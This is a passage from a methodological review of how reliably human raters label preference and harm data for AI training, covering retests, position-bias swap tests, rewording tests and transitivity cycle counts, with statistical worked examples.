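| **Low self-agreement** | Ambiguous, difficult or badly labeled (36.5%) | Systematic errors or changed values (9.0%) |

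To test the matrix, two researchers read the items and called each one subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. If the matrix worked, subjective items would have high self-agreement and ambiguous ones would not, but the three groups did not differ significantly on the two measures taken together (p = 0.26).

This failure is hard to interpret because the experts were a poor standard and the measurements were noisy. Before the experts discussed their differences, their kappa was 0.47 on entailment, 0.26 on offensive language, 0.11 on sentiment and 0.02 on anaphora, the last barely better than chance. With 16 raters, an item's self-agreement has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so many items must have landed in the wrong cell. These errors may account for most of the 9% of items in the bottom-right cell, a combination that should be rare. The matrix is better suited to describing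 a whole task than to diagnosing single items, unless many raters label each item twice.

Pooling labels hides much of the instability. The majority vote of the 22 hate-speech raters stayed the same on 88.4% of texts, while the average rater's own label stayed the same on only 74.5%. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) had a crowd judge which of two arguments was better, with about 16 usable labels per pair, and relabeled 500 pairs a few months later. The share of raters who chose a given argument correlated at 0.81 between the two rounds. This wasn't strictly a retest, because the second crowd may have been different people. The sample also included only pairs on which at least 70% had agreed the first time, and leaving out close calls tends to raise a correlation. The result still shows that a dataset can be fairly reproducible without any evidence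 that individual raters are. A preference dataset with one label per comparison doesn't benefit from averaging across raters.

### Retesting comparisons of AI outputs

The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used labels much closer to the ones developers use. In each pair of replies, one drew on personal information about the participant and the other did not. An AI model had selected the pairs in which this information made the most difference, so the two replies were not nearly identical.

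With only 75 repeated comparisons, the margins of error are wide:

| First label | Same reply preferred again | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 75% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 78% |

The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has an interval of about −7 to 37 points. These ranges are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 75 comparisons were independent, when they came from only ten people, some of whom may be much more consistent than others. Self-agreement of 90% or more still looks unlikely for comparisons like these, but the result can't show that preferences between AI outputs are less stable than hate-speech labels.

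The scale also had a middle option, "about the same", which participants used for 18% of the judgments in the main collection. Someone who first called one reply slightly better and then called the two about the same would count as inconsistent. Some of the 32% who didn't prefer the same reply again may therefore have moved to the middle option rather than reversed their preference. If forced to choose, a few of them would have picked the same reply again by chance.

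The researchers note that their reward model predicts strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy, close to the 73.9% retest agreement. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a retest compares two noisy labels and a prediction has to match only one. Leaving ties aside, if participants chose their favorite with the same probability on every pair, 73.9% agreement would put that probability, and the best possible accuracy, at about 85%. If they were certain about some pairs and chose at random on the others, the best possible accuracy would be 74%. The model could therefore have between about 1 and 12 percentage points left to gain, and the retest agreement rate isn't enough to narrow that range.

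### Accidental repeats in PRISM

Some existing datasets contain unplanned repeats. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people in many countries had with 21 language models. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the highest-scoring model then gave two replies to each later message. Participants scored every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as 1 to 100 without showing the number.

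In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM for raters who had scored replies to nearly identical messages. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%). They also report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs.

Both figures can be true, because one pools all the pairs and the other is the median of the raters' individual rates. Suppose one rater has 16 pairs, two others have two pairs each, and each of the three contradicts themselves once. Then 3 of the 20 pairs are inconsistent, or 15%, but the median rater's rate is 50%.

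That is probably only part of the explanation, because the 19.9% and the 56.4% appear to describe different sets of pairs. In an earlier draft, about 27% of raters had at least one inconsistent pair. If the other 73% had none, the median over the same pairs would be zero. The median fits much better with a far larger pool in an appendix, which has 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent.

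The larger figure is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency, because the similarity threshold applies to the users' messages, while the replies can be completely different. Four replies to one opening message make six pairs, so 8,011 conversations would produce about 48,000 pairs, roughly the size of the larger pool. If the pool is made up of these pairs, a rater who gave a good reply 80 and a bad one 40 would count as inconsistent for doing what the task asked. The smaller set has the same problem to a lesser degree, since only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies.

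The most informative cases are the 44 in which the message, the reply and the model were all the same. Their scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four types:

| Type | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real opinion | 25 | 36.5 | An accurate reply about burying a geocache, scored 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a judgment on the spot | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
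| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads the reply or the task | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | A reply agreeing that a good person can't lead an insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same policy question at different times. The clearest example of one in PRISM is the rater who scored a stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. A constructed preference depends on what the rater happens to notice. For example, the reply about Kanye West looks balanced to someone thinking about fairness and evasive to someone who wanted an answer.

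The 57% share for non-attitudes, like the other shares, applies only to the 44 inconsistent cases, not to preference labels in general. Each case was included because its scores were at least 15 points apart, and identical exchanges that received similar scores were left out. Without the number of consistent repeats, the shares can't be used to calculate a rate of self-agreement. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the sample can't provide base rates.

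In sorting the cases, the researchers also judged whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. This pattern is largely a result of classifying the cases partly by their content, though the researchers present it as evidence that the types are meaningful.

PRISM's repeated scores were also probably minutes apart, not days or weeks, since the whole task took 70 minutes on average. Two identical replies from one model could have appeared side by side. Raters usually saw several replies together and may have used the slider to rank them, so a plain greeting might get 100 beside a worse reply and 50 beside a better one. This would make some of the large differences less alarming, perhaps including the one for "Hello", though such a rater still wouldn't have a fixed score for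 a reply.

### Ten sessions with the same choices

With more than two sessions, researchers can see whether someone leans consistently towards one answer. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. These are moral judgments, not comparisons of AI outputs, but they have the same form as preference labels, and researchers have used such answers to train models of people's moral views.

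Participants did up to ten sessions of 60 choices each over two weeks. Six choices recurred, three designed to be easy and three to be hard. The larger of the two studies recruited 82 people and analysed the 52 who gave at least 300 answers. It showed each recurring choice twice per session.

Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. It was at least 99% on the three easy choices and between 85.8% and 87.9% on the hard ones. Stability gives higher figures than self-agreement would, because it can't fall below 50%, and someone who answered by tossing a coin twenty times would score about 59% on average. Given how much stability varied between people, a figure of 87% means that two randomly chosen answers from the same person would match about 80% of the time. In the smaller study, stability was higher on the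 three choices meant to be hard, at 90% to 95%, but only one of them really divided people.

Carelessness doesn't explain much of the instability. In the larger study, participants saw a confirmation window after each choice and went back less than 2% of the time, so few of the changes can have been misclicks. The researchers also discarded every session in which someone failed an attention check. On the hard choices, participants took longer when they went against their usual answer. For one pair of patients, they took an average of 13.7 seconds to do so, compared with 9.1 seconds to give their usual answer.

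Close calls fit the evidence better than inattention does. The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate, from each person's answers, how much weight that person gave to features such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. They then used those weights to calculate how far apart the two patients were for that person. On the hard choices, people were more stable when the gap was larger, with a correlation of 0.43. Some of that correlation is built in, because the recurring choices supplied about a fifth of the answers behind the estimates, and a person who kept switching would pull their own estimated gap towards zero. Still, the longer response times also suggest that people were torn.

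Some participants may also have changed how they decided. Models fitted to one session's answers made significantly different predictions from models fitted to another's, and Boerstler and colleagues take this as a sign that people's decision rules may shift. Distinguishing a shifted rule from indecision takes more than two rounds of labels, because a person whose rule has shifted would tend to give one answer in early sessions and the other in later ones, while a person who is torn would switch back and forth.

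The patients' left and right positions also changed at random between showings, so a participant who favored whoever was on the left would look inconsistent even without changing their mind. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two chatbot replies were. It also repeated pairs after a delay with the order reversed, so either the delay or the new position could explain a changed rating.

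## Reversed order and reworded items: the same question shown differently

A swap test checks for position bias by showing a rater reply A on the left and reply B on the right, then showing the pair again later with the positions reversed. The two answers can combine in four ways:

| | Second showing (B left, A right): chooses A | Second showing: chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First showing (A left, B right): chooses A** | A twice | Left position twice |
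| **First showing: chooses B** | Right position twice | B twice |

### Separating position bias from random error

Let $p_L$ be the probability that the rater chooses A when it is on the left, and $p_R$ the probability that they choose it when it is on the right. Choosing A on the left leads to either "A twice" or "left twice", and choosing A on the right leads to either "A twice" or "right twice". Subtracting one from the other removes the "A twice" cases, so

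$$P(\text{left twice}) - P(\text{right twice}) = p_L - p_R.$$

For a rater with no position bias, the difference between the two probabilities is zero. Slips and indecision still change some answers, but equally often in both directions, so any lasting imbalance is position bias. For example, a rater who firmly prefers A and slips one time in ten will choose the left position twice on 9% of pairs and the right position twice on another 9%.

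Suppose a rater sees 100 pairs in both orders, choosing the same reply both times on 74, the left position twice on 18 and the right position twice on 8. McNemar's test compares the two kinds of change:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(18-8)^2}{18+8} \approx 3.85, \qquad p \approx 0.050$$

The exact version of the test calculates the probability that 26 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 8, which is 7.6%. A company with a 5% cut-off would therefore not flag this rater under the exact version, but would under the other. The exact version is safer with so few changed answers. The estimated bias is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 20. The company would need about 200 swapped pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point bias.

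The test ignores the 74 unchanged pairs because each contributes one left choice and one right choice. Across all 200 labels, the rater chose the left reply 110 times. If those labels came from 200 different pairs, the imbalance would be unremarkable (p = 0.16), since the better reply might have been on the left slightly more often by chance.

Designers also need to randomize which reply starts on the left. If reply A always starts there, a rater who switches from preferring A to preferring B between the two showings will choose the left reply both times, and the change of mind will look like position bias.

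### Why reversed repeats need same-order repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues propose measuring order consistency as the share of pairs on which a rater gives the same answer in both orders. In the example above, that share is 74%. But a rater with no position bias and an error rate of 15% would also score about 74%, because the rater judges each pair twice and can make an error either time.

Repeating some pairs in their original order after the same delay shows how often answers change without a reversal. If 26% of answers change on reversed repeats and 24% change on same-order repeats, the reversal accounts for only about two percentage points. When the two labels are independent, the extra changes from reversing the order equal the average of $(p_L-p_R)^2$ across pairs, where $p_L$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities of choosing a given item when it is on the left and on the right. A bias of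 10 percentage points on every pair adds only one percentage point of changed answers, which would be almost impossible to detect. Comparing how often labelers choose the left side both times with how often they choose the right side both times is much more sensitive to a small, uniform bias.

However, the same-order comparison can detect biases that cancel out. A rater might always choose the left reply on one tenth of pairs, perhaps because both replies are long and the rater stops reading, and always choose the right reply on another tenth. The left and right choices balance, but reversing the order changes which reply the rater chooses on 20% of pairs.

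*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that an AI judge changed its choice on 1.4% of identical repeats but on about 9% of pairs shown in reverse order. The human studies discussed below lack the same-order repeats needed for this comparison. The kidney-allocation study by Boerstler and colleagues may already contain the human data for it, because it placed the patients in random order, so any two showings of the same choice had about an even chance of using the same order.

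### What randomizing the order does

Many labeling projects randomize the order each time a rater sees a pair. Each reply then gets the favored position half the time, so neither gains an advantage, and the expected share of raters choosing A is the average of $p_L$ and $p_R$. But the bias remains in the individual labels as noise.

Suppose a rater has firm preferences but clicks the left reply without reading on a fifth of the pairs. On half of those, the left reply is the one they would have chosen anyway, so their error rate is 10%. Without a record of which reply was on the left, nobody could distinguish this rater's labels from those of a careful rater who makes a mistake on one pair in ten.

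Pooled data won't identify the rater either. Left choices could even make up exactly half of all the labels if some raters lean left and others lean right. To find out who has a bias, a company has to record the positions and count each rater's left choices separately. (The same records allow a statistical model to include a position term.)

A rater with a bias of 10 percentage points chooses the left reply 55% of the time. Detecting this bias takes about 780 ordinary labels, compared with 400 labels for the 200 swapped pairs in the earlier example. But the rater produces ordinary labels anyway, so counting left choices takes less extra work when the rater labels hundreds of pairs a week. Neither method works for a rater who labels only ten pairs.

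### How much position matters to human raters

The best evidence against an average position bias comes from studies that balanced the positions of the replies. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, 300 raters each compared ten pairs in randomly assigned positions and showed no significant preference for the first or second reply (χ² = 0.29, p = 0.593). If the test compared totals across the roughly 2,940 usable comparisons, the split was about 50.5% to 49.5%, which would make an average bias of more than about five percentage points unlikely. However, the text stayed blurred until a rater moved the mouse over it, which may have encouraged more even reading than an ordinary screen does. Ten comparisons per rater are also too few to show whether some raters favored the first reply and others the second.

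In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) ran a swap test on people comparing AI replies in ten Indian languages. They duplicated 10% of the comparisons, about 1,970, with the replies reversed. The verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average, and they concluded that position bias was very low. That is probably right about the average, since each AI model supplied the first and second reply equally often and raters chose the two positions about equally.

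The 90% figure is less informative about individual raters, because three people judged each comparison and the majority decided. It seems to measure how stable majority verdicts are. If three raters share a preference and each errs 14% of the time, their majority verdict will stay the same on about 90% of repeats, but each rater's own answer will stay the same on only 76%. Watts and colleagues also don't divide the changed verdicts into "first twice" and "second twice".

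*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that people have order biases, although smaller ones than many AI judges, but its result could also come from raters with no position bias. In the study, 75 people judged 750 pairs of AI responses and chose the same position in both orders 20% of the time. That figure counts only the position, first or last, that had the higher rate. Someone choosing at random would pick the first position twice on 25% of pairs and the last position twice on another 25%. A rater with no position bias who chooses their favorite 72% of the time would do each on 20% of pairs. Without the rate for the other position, we can't tell where the bias falls between zero and 20 percentage points.

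*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer imbalance in an earlier NVIDIA collection of about 9,100 tasks. Raters preferred the second reply in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with the rest averaging out to a tie. With this many tasks, chance is not a plausible explanation. The researchers suggest that the second reply may have made a stronger impression because raters read it last, or that stronger models may have supplied more of the second replies.

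Separate helpfulness scores show a similar gap, with the second reply ahead in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. Raters saw both replies when they gave these scores, so position could have affected the scores too, and the gap doesn't clearly favor the explanation about stronger models.

The distribution of preferences suggests position bias more than a general difference in quality. "Slightly better" labels account for most of the imbalance, with 18.5% for the second reply and 14.8% for the first. For stronger preferences, the shares are about 23.1% and 21.7%. Position should matter most when the two replies are close in quality, whereas a general difference in quality should tilt strong preferences at least as much as slight ones. Only random placement or a swap test could settle the question.

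For the later and larger NVIDIA collection, Wang and colleagues report an average preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to +3 and describe the position bias as low. But this average combines a lean towards the first reply on coding tasks (−0.128) with small leans towards the second reply elsewhere. The coding average is about six standard errors from zero and twice the size of the overall average in the earlier collection (0.065). The researchers compare these averages with the standard deviation of the labels (about 2), which makes any position effect look small because the standard deviation mostly reflects differences in quality between replies. Here too, uneven placement of the models could explain the lean.

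Together, these results suggest that position bias in ordinary preference labeling averages at most a few percentage points, perhaps concentrated on close calls. They provide almost no evidence of how much it varies between raters.

### Identical replies as catch items

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* checked ratings with both reversed repeats and catch items, which show the same reply on both sides. Eight raters scored pairs of chatbot replies for overall similarity from 1 to 5. A day later, they scored the same pairs separately for meaning and for form. In each round, every rater saw three pairs again with the order reversed, at least 12 items after the first showing.

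| Score | Exactly the same on the repeat | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 0.33 points |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 0.25 points |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.21 points |

No score moved by more than one point, which is a good result. But with only 24 repeats for each kind of score, the true rate of larger changes could still be as high as about 12%. The result is also weak evidence about position bias in preference labels. Two replies are equally similar whichever is on the left, so a rater's bias toward the left reply would not show up in a similarity score.

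Each rater also saw two catch items per round, for which the correct score was 5. Raters gave that score in 46 of 48 cases, and the other two were 4s that one rater gave to the same item. Yet the same group of raters changed a third of their overall scores on the reversed repeats. A rater who gave every pair a 5 would also pass every catch item.

Showing raters two identical replies could reveal more in preference labeling. Neither reply is better, so if raters have to choose one, any consistent lean towards one side comes from position. A rater who calls one of them "much better" probably isn't reading. However, attentive raters will notice the duplication and may click the left reply for convenience. The test would then overstate their position bias on real close calls, where they are still looking for a difference.

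### Rewording the item

Unlike a swap test, which changes where the text appears, a rewording test changes the wording but is meant to keep the meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental rewordings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts to an AI system from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. Across those three, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

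The average conceals large differences between the pairs:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm ratings | Within 15 points | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89.0% | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63.3% | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58.2% | 24.2% |

One Goldman Sachs prompt is about which degrees are most common among senior executives, and the other is about where the chief executive went to college. They are equivalent only in being harmless, and nearly everyone rated both close to zero. Without them, 61% of the scores are within 15 points of each other and 23% are more than 30 points apart.

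The prompts in the other two pairs are closer in meaning, but not identical. One of the app prompts asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other drops this condition and asks for detailed steps. Ghafouri and colleagues say elsewhere in their analysis that a prompt with an explicit safety purpose should receive a lower harm rating. By that standard, a rater who rated the second prompt as more harmful was reasonable.

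In the reactor pair, one prompt is about how to raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other is about how to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater gave them 100 and 0, a gap that is hard to justify by their difference in meaning. A smaller gap might mean the rater thought the first sounded like sabotage and the second like recklessness.

The averages help distinguish an effect of wording from random variation, as the imbalance does in a swap test. Ratings of the reactor prompts fell by 14.9 points on average from the first wording to the second, so the change pushed raters in a common direction. The average for the app prompts barely changed, although more than a fifth of raters moved by over 30 points, because their changes went both ways and cancelled out. That could mean that different people reacted to different words, but it would also happen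 if people used a 100-point scale erratically.

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the large changes as a sign that raters construct their preferences on the spot. To support this, they would need to know how much ratings vary when the wording stays the same. They can't measure this with the PluriHarms data because no rater saw an identical prompt twice.

The method of finding the pairs is also weak. The researchers used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.7. Four of the seven pairs that passed differed enough in meaning that the researchers expected different harm ratings. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, the correlation between embedding similarity and human judgments of similarity in meaning was only 0.42, although that study used a different embedding model and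 compared replies instead of prompts. The final decision about equivalence therefore depended on one researcher, who judged all seven pairs. The 281 observations from the equivalent pairs cover only three examples of rewording.

The headline inconsistency rate in PluriHarms has a more serious problem, because it includes the four pairs that were supposed to receive different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 240 of 673 comparisons (35.7%) were inconsistent by the same 15-point rule they applied to PRISM. In 106 of those 240, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, and the paper's later analysis counts these cases as consistent.

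Mistakes in the opposite direction are better evidence of unreliable ratings. On the four non-equivalent pairs, raters scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 31 of 392 cases (7.9%). One rater scored a request for a story about children tormenting a cat at 100, then scored a more graphic version at 6. This evidence still depends on a researcher's view of which prompt is worse, though few people would disagree about the cat stories.

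Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey with 15 people and two pairs of reworded prompts. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the shift was statistically significant for one of them (p = 0.025). Only two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, since an average shift that large would normally involve more people.

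Another variation in the survey kept the prompt and reply the same but changed the question from how much the participant liked the answer to how much they preferred it. This is a better model for testing preference labels because a company can reword its instructions without changing either reply. Rewording a reply would be a poor test because raters are supposed to judge how it is written. The company would still need to repeat some items with the original instructions to measure how often raters change their answers when the wording stays the same.

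## Transitivity triads: counting cycles in a rater's choices

A triad tests consistency without showing any pair twice. The rater compares A with B, B with C, and A with C, ideally with other work in between, and the three answers either fit a ranking or form a cycle. If the rater has to choose one output each time, there are eight ways to answer:

| A or B? | B or C? | A or C? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
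| A | B | A | A, B, C |
| A | B | C | **Cycle** |
| A | C | A | A, C, B |
| A | C | C | C, A, B |
| B | B | A | B, A, C |
| B | B | C | B, C, A |
| B | C | A | **Cycle** |
| B | C | C | C, B, A |

A rater who tosses a coin for every comparison produces a cycle in 25% of triads on average, so a rate of 12% is about halfway between perfectly transitive choices and guessing.

### Counting cycles among more than three outputs

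Five outputs make ten pairs and ten triads. Nobody has to inspect the triads one by one, because Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, showed how to get the number of cycles from each output's wins alone. In every triad that isn't a cycle, exactly one output beats the other two. An output with $s_i$ wins does this in $\binom{s_i}{2}$ triads, so adding these up gives the number of ordered triads, and the rest are cycles:

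$$d = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{s_i}{2}$$

Suppose a rater ranks five outputs A, B, C, D, E and follows that ranking in nine of the ten comparisons, but picks E over A.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Triads in which it beats both others | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Seven triads are ordered and the other three are cycles. In one cycle, A beats B, B beats E and E beats A. The other two cycles have C or D in place of B.

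The coefficient of consistence, ζ, compares this count with the largest number of cycles possible. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give the formula as

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{d}{d_{\max}}, \qquad d_{\max} = \begin{cases} n(n^2-1)/24 & n \text{ odd} \\ n(n^2-4)/24 & n \text{ even.}\end{cases}$$

With five outputs the maximum is 5 cycles, so this rater's ζ is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Choosing at random gives an average of 2.5 cycles and a ζ of 0.5, so one odd label out of ten has given a careful rater a slightly lower score than the average for guessing. If the rater had instead picked B over A, the answers would have fitted the ranking B, A, C, D, E, with no cycles and a ζ of 1. In general, reversing the choice between two outputs creates one cycle for every output ranked between them.

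Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, complained that Kendall and Babington Smith had justified counting triads only by its simplicity and convenience. He preferred to count the fewest choices that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, which is one in this example. This count describes the rater's choices more fairly, but it also misses swapped neighbours and takes much more computing when there are many outputs.

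### From the cycle rate to an error rate

Suppose a rater's true order is A, B, C and each label is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. A cycle appears if only the A–C label is wrong, or if the A–B and B–C labels are both wrong and A–C is right:

$$P(\text{cycle}) = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

The cycle rate is exactly half the rate at which the same rater would change their answer on repeat items. At an error rate of 15%, cycles appear in 12.75% of triads and answers change on 25.5% of repeats. About 39% of triads then contain at least one wrong label, so two thirds of the triads with a mistake have no cycle and look consistent.

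In practice triads miss more than this, because errors aren't equally likely on every pair. A single error produces a cycle only if it falls on A and C, the most distant pair, which the rater is least likely to get wrong. The table compares a rater with a constant error rate to raters who choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with outputs spaced one or two points apart.

| | Constant 15% errors | Outputs one point apart | Outputs two points apart |
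|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that go against the order | 15.0% | 21.9% | 8.5% |
| Triads with a cycle | 12.8% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| Repeats with a changed answer | 25.5% | 33.2% | 15.2% |

The first two raters have almost the same cycle rate, although the second goes against their own order 1.5 times as often as the first. For the third rater, the simple formula converts the cycle rate to an ε of 2.9%, about a third of the true figure. A low cycle rate is good evidence that a rater orders clearly different outputs sensibly, but it is weak evidence about how they handle close calls.

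Triads also require a larger sample than repeats. Distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 15% one takes about 28 repeats or 62 separate triads, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the worse rater. The 62 triads contain 186 comparisons, but none is a duplicate, and the company can use them all for training. If it already planned to collect several outputs per prompt and compare every pair, the check requires no extra labeling.

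### The Transitivity Satisfaction Rate

In *Quadrant of Euphoria*, Chen, Chang and colleagues used cycle counting to set a pass mark for raters' work. They built a website where members of the public compared versions of an audio or video clip, and they scored each run of comparisons by its Transitivity Satisfaction Rate (TSR), the number of triplets that satisfy transitivity divided by the number to which transitivity may apply. They suggest as a rule of thumb that a fully attentive participant can easily exceed 0.8, and in their own studies they rewarded only runs that scored at least 0.8.

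If the TSR is the share of triads that aren't cycles, a threshold of 0.8 is a very weak test for five outputs, because it allows two cycles in ten triads. Ten forced choices can come out in 1,024 ways, and 480 of them have two cycles or fewer, so a rater who decided every choice by coin toss would pass 47% of the time.

However, the reported scores don't fit that definition. *Crowdsourcing Multimedia QoE Evaluation*, a fuller account of the method by the same group (Wu, Chen and colleagues), reports that the scores of untrustworthy runs clustered around 0.4 to 0.5. Participants compared six clips, which make 20 triads. At most eight of these can be cycles, so the share of ordered triads can't fall below 0.6.

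The program probably looks for every chain in which X beats Y and Y beats Z, then checks whether X beats Z. An ordered triad contains one such chain, which passes, while a cycle contains three, which all fail. With T ordered triads and C cycles, the score is then T/(T + 3C). A rater choosing at random among six clips typically produces five or six cycles and so scores 0.50 or 0.44, which matches the untrustworthy runs.

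For five outputs, the two definitions give very different results:

| Cycles | Answer patterns (of 1,024) | ζ | Share of ordered triads | T/(T + 3C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 120 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 240 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 240 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 280 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 24 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Under the chain definition, only the 120 patterns with no cycles reach 0.8, so 12% of raters who choose at random pass instead of 47%. A study that reuses the threshold therefore also needs to use the matching formula.

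Wu and colleagues later set the threshold at 0.75, the TSR that best separated trustworthy from untrustworthy runs in their data. They counted a run as untrustworthy if it went against the consensus on any of the five most distinct pairs of clips, or if the participant rushed the last two comparisons. At 0.75, 97% of trustworthy runs and 14% of untrustworthy ones passed. These figures somewhat overstate how well the TSR separates the two groups, because runs that failed the first rule were almost bound to get a low TSR too. The most distinct pairs tend to be far apart in the ranking, and reversing the best and worst of six clips creates four cycles by itself.

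With six clips, two cycles give a TSR of exactly 0.75. Wu and colleagues say that a trustworthy run has to score higher than that, which leaves room for only one cycle. About 5% of coin-tossers would manage this, so the threshold is good at excluding pure guessing. But it also excludes many people who are not guessing:

| Error rate on every pair | Chance of at most one cycle among six clips |
|---|---|
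| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 73% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 15% | 35% |
| 50% (guessing) | 5% |

A participant who gets 90% of comparisons right is about as likely to fail as to pass. Real participants make most of their errors on similar clips, and those errors cause fewer cycles, so these pass rates are probably too low. Even so, one run of 15 comparisons is a small sample for deciding whether someone was paying attention.

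Chen and colleagues also argue that raters can't cheat systematically, because the program randomizes the order of the pairs and the positions of the clips within them. They say raters can score well only by answering honestly or by being consistently wrong. This may be true of audio clips, but a rater of written replies who always picks the longer one will pass triads as easily as repeats, because lengths form a ranking. Randomizing positions is still necessary, because if A always appears to the left of B and C, and B to the left of C, a rater who always clicks the left-hand reply will also get a perfect score.

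### More outputs and more options

Guessing is easier to detect when the set of outputs is larger. Iida's *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix* lists the maximum number of cycles a rater can have and still pass Kendall and Babington Smith's test. A rater passes if someone choosing by coin toss would have at most a 5% chance of producing as few cycles.

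| Outputs | Comparisons | Triads | Coin-tosser's average cycles | Most cycles allowed | Coin-tosser's chance of no cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | no valid test | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | no valid test | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | no valid test | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 1 (at 5.1%) | 2.2% |
| 7 | 21 | 35 | 8.75 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 9 | 36 | 84 | 21 | 13 | under 0.001% |

With five outputs or fewer, even a perfect ranking isn't enough to rule out guessing at the 5% level, although a company can combine results from several prompts. With nine outputs, a rater with a constant error rate of 15% would average about 11 cycles and usually pass. The test can show that a rater is doing better than chance, which is a low standard for paid work.

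For a given cycle rate, the coefficient of consistence (ζ) also falls as the number of outputs, *n*, grows. Pokharel and colleagues show that ζ = 1 − *k* × cycle rate, where *k* depends only on *n*. The factor *k* is 1 for three outputs, 2 for five and 2.8 for nine, and it approaches 4 as *n* increases. For example, a cycle rate of 12.75% gives a ζ of 0.87 with three outputs, 0.75 with five and 0.64 with nine. The cycle rate is therefore easier to compare across projects.

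If raters can declare ties, three comparisons have 27 possible combinations of answers, of which 13 fit a ranking that may include ties. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, therefore puts the chance level of consistency at 48%, compared with 75% for forced choices, and uses it to calculate a kappa. Most of the inconsistent combinations are not cycles. A rater might find A and B equally good, and B and C equally good, but prefer A to C. This violates transitivity in the strict sense, but we would expect it from a rater who notices a difference only when it is large enough.

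Labels that record how strongly a rater prefers one item to another allow a stricter test, since a rater who puts A one point above B and B one point above C should put A about two points above C. Singh and Davidov (2026) develop such tests for scored comparisons. They report that, for a fixed number of items, these tests detect cyclic preferences substantially better than the Kendall and Babington Smith test.

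### When a rater has compared only some of the pairs

All these counts require complete triads, and ordinary labeling produces few of them. If a rater sees each pair with probability *p*, they see all three pairs in a triad with probability $p^3$, so a rater who sees a fifth of the pairs completes fewer than 1% of the triads. Pokharel and colleagues point out that the cycle rate among complete triads is an unbiased estimate if the rater sees a random selection of pairs. However, the estimate may be very imprecise.

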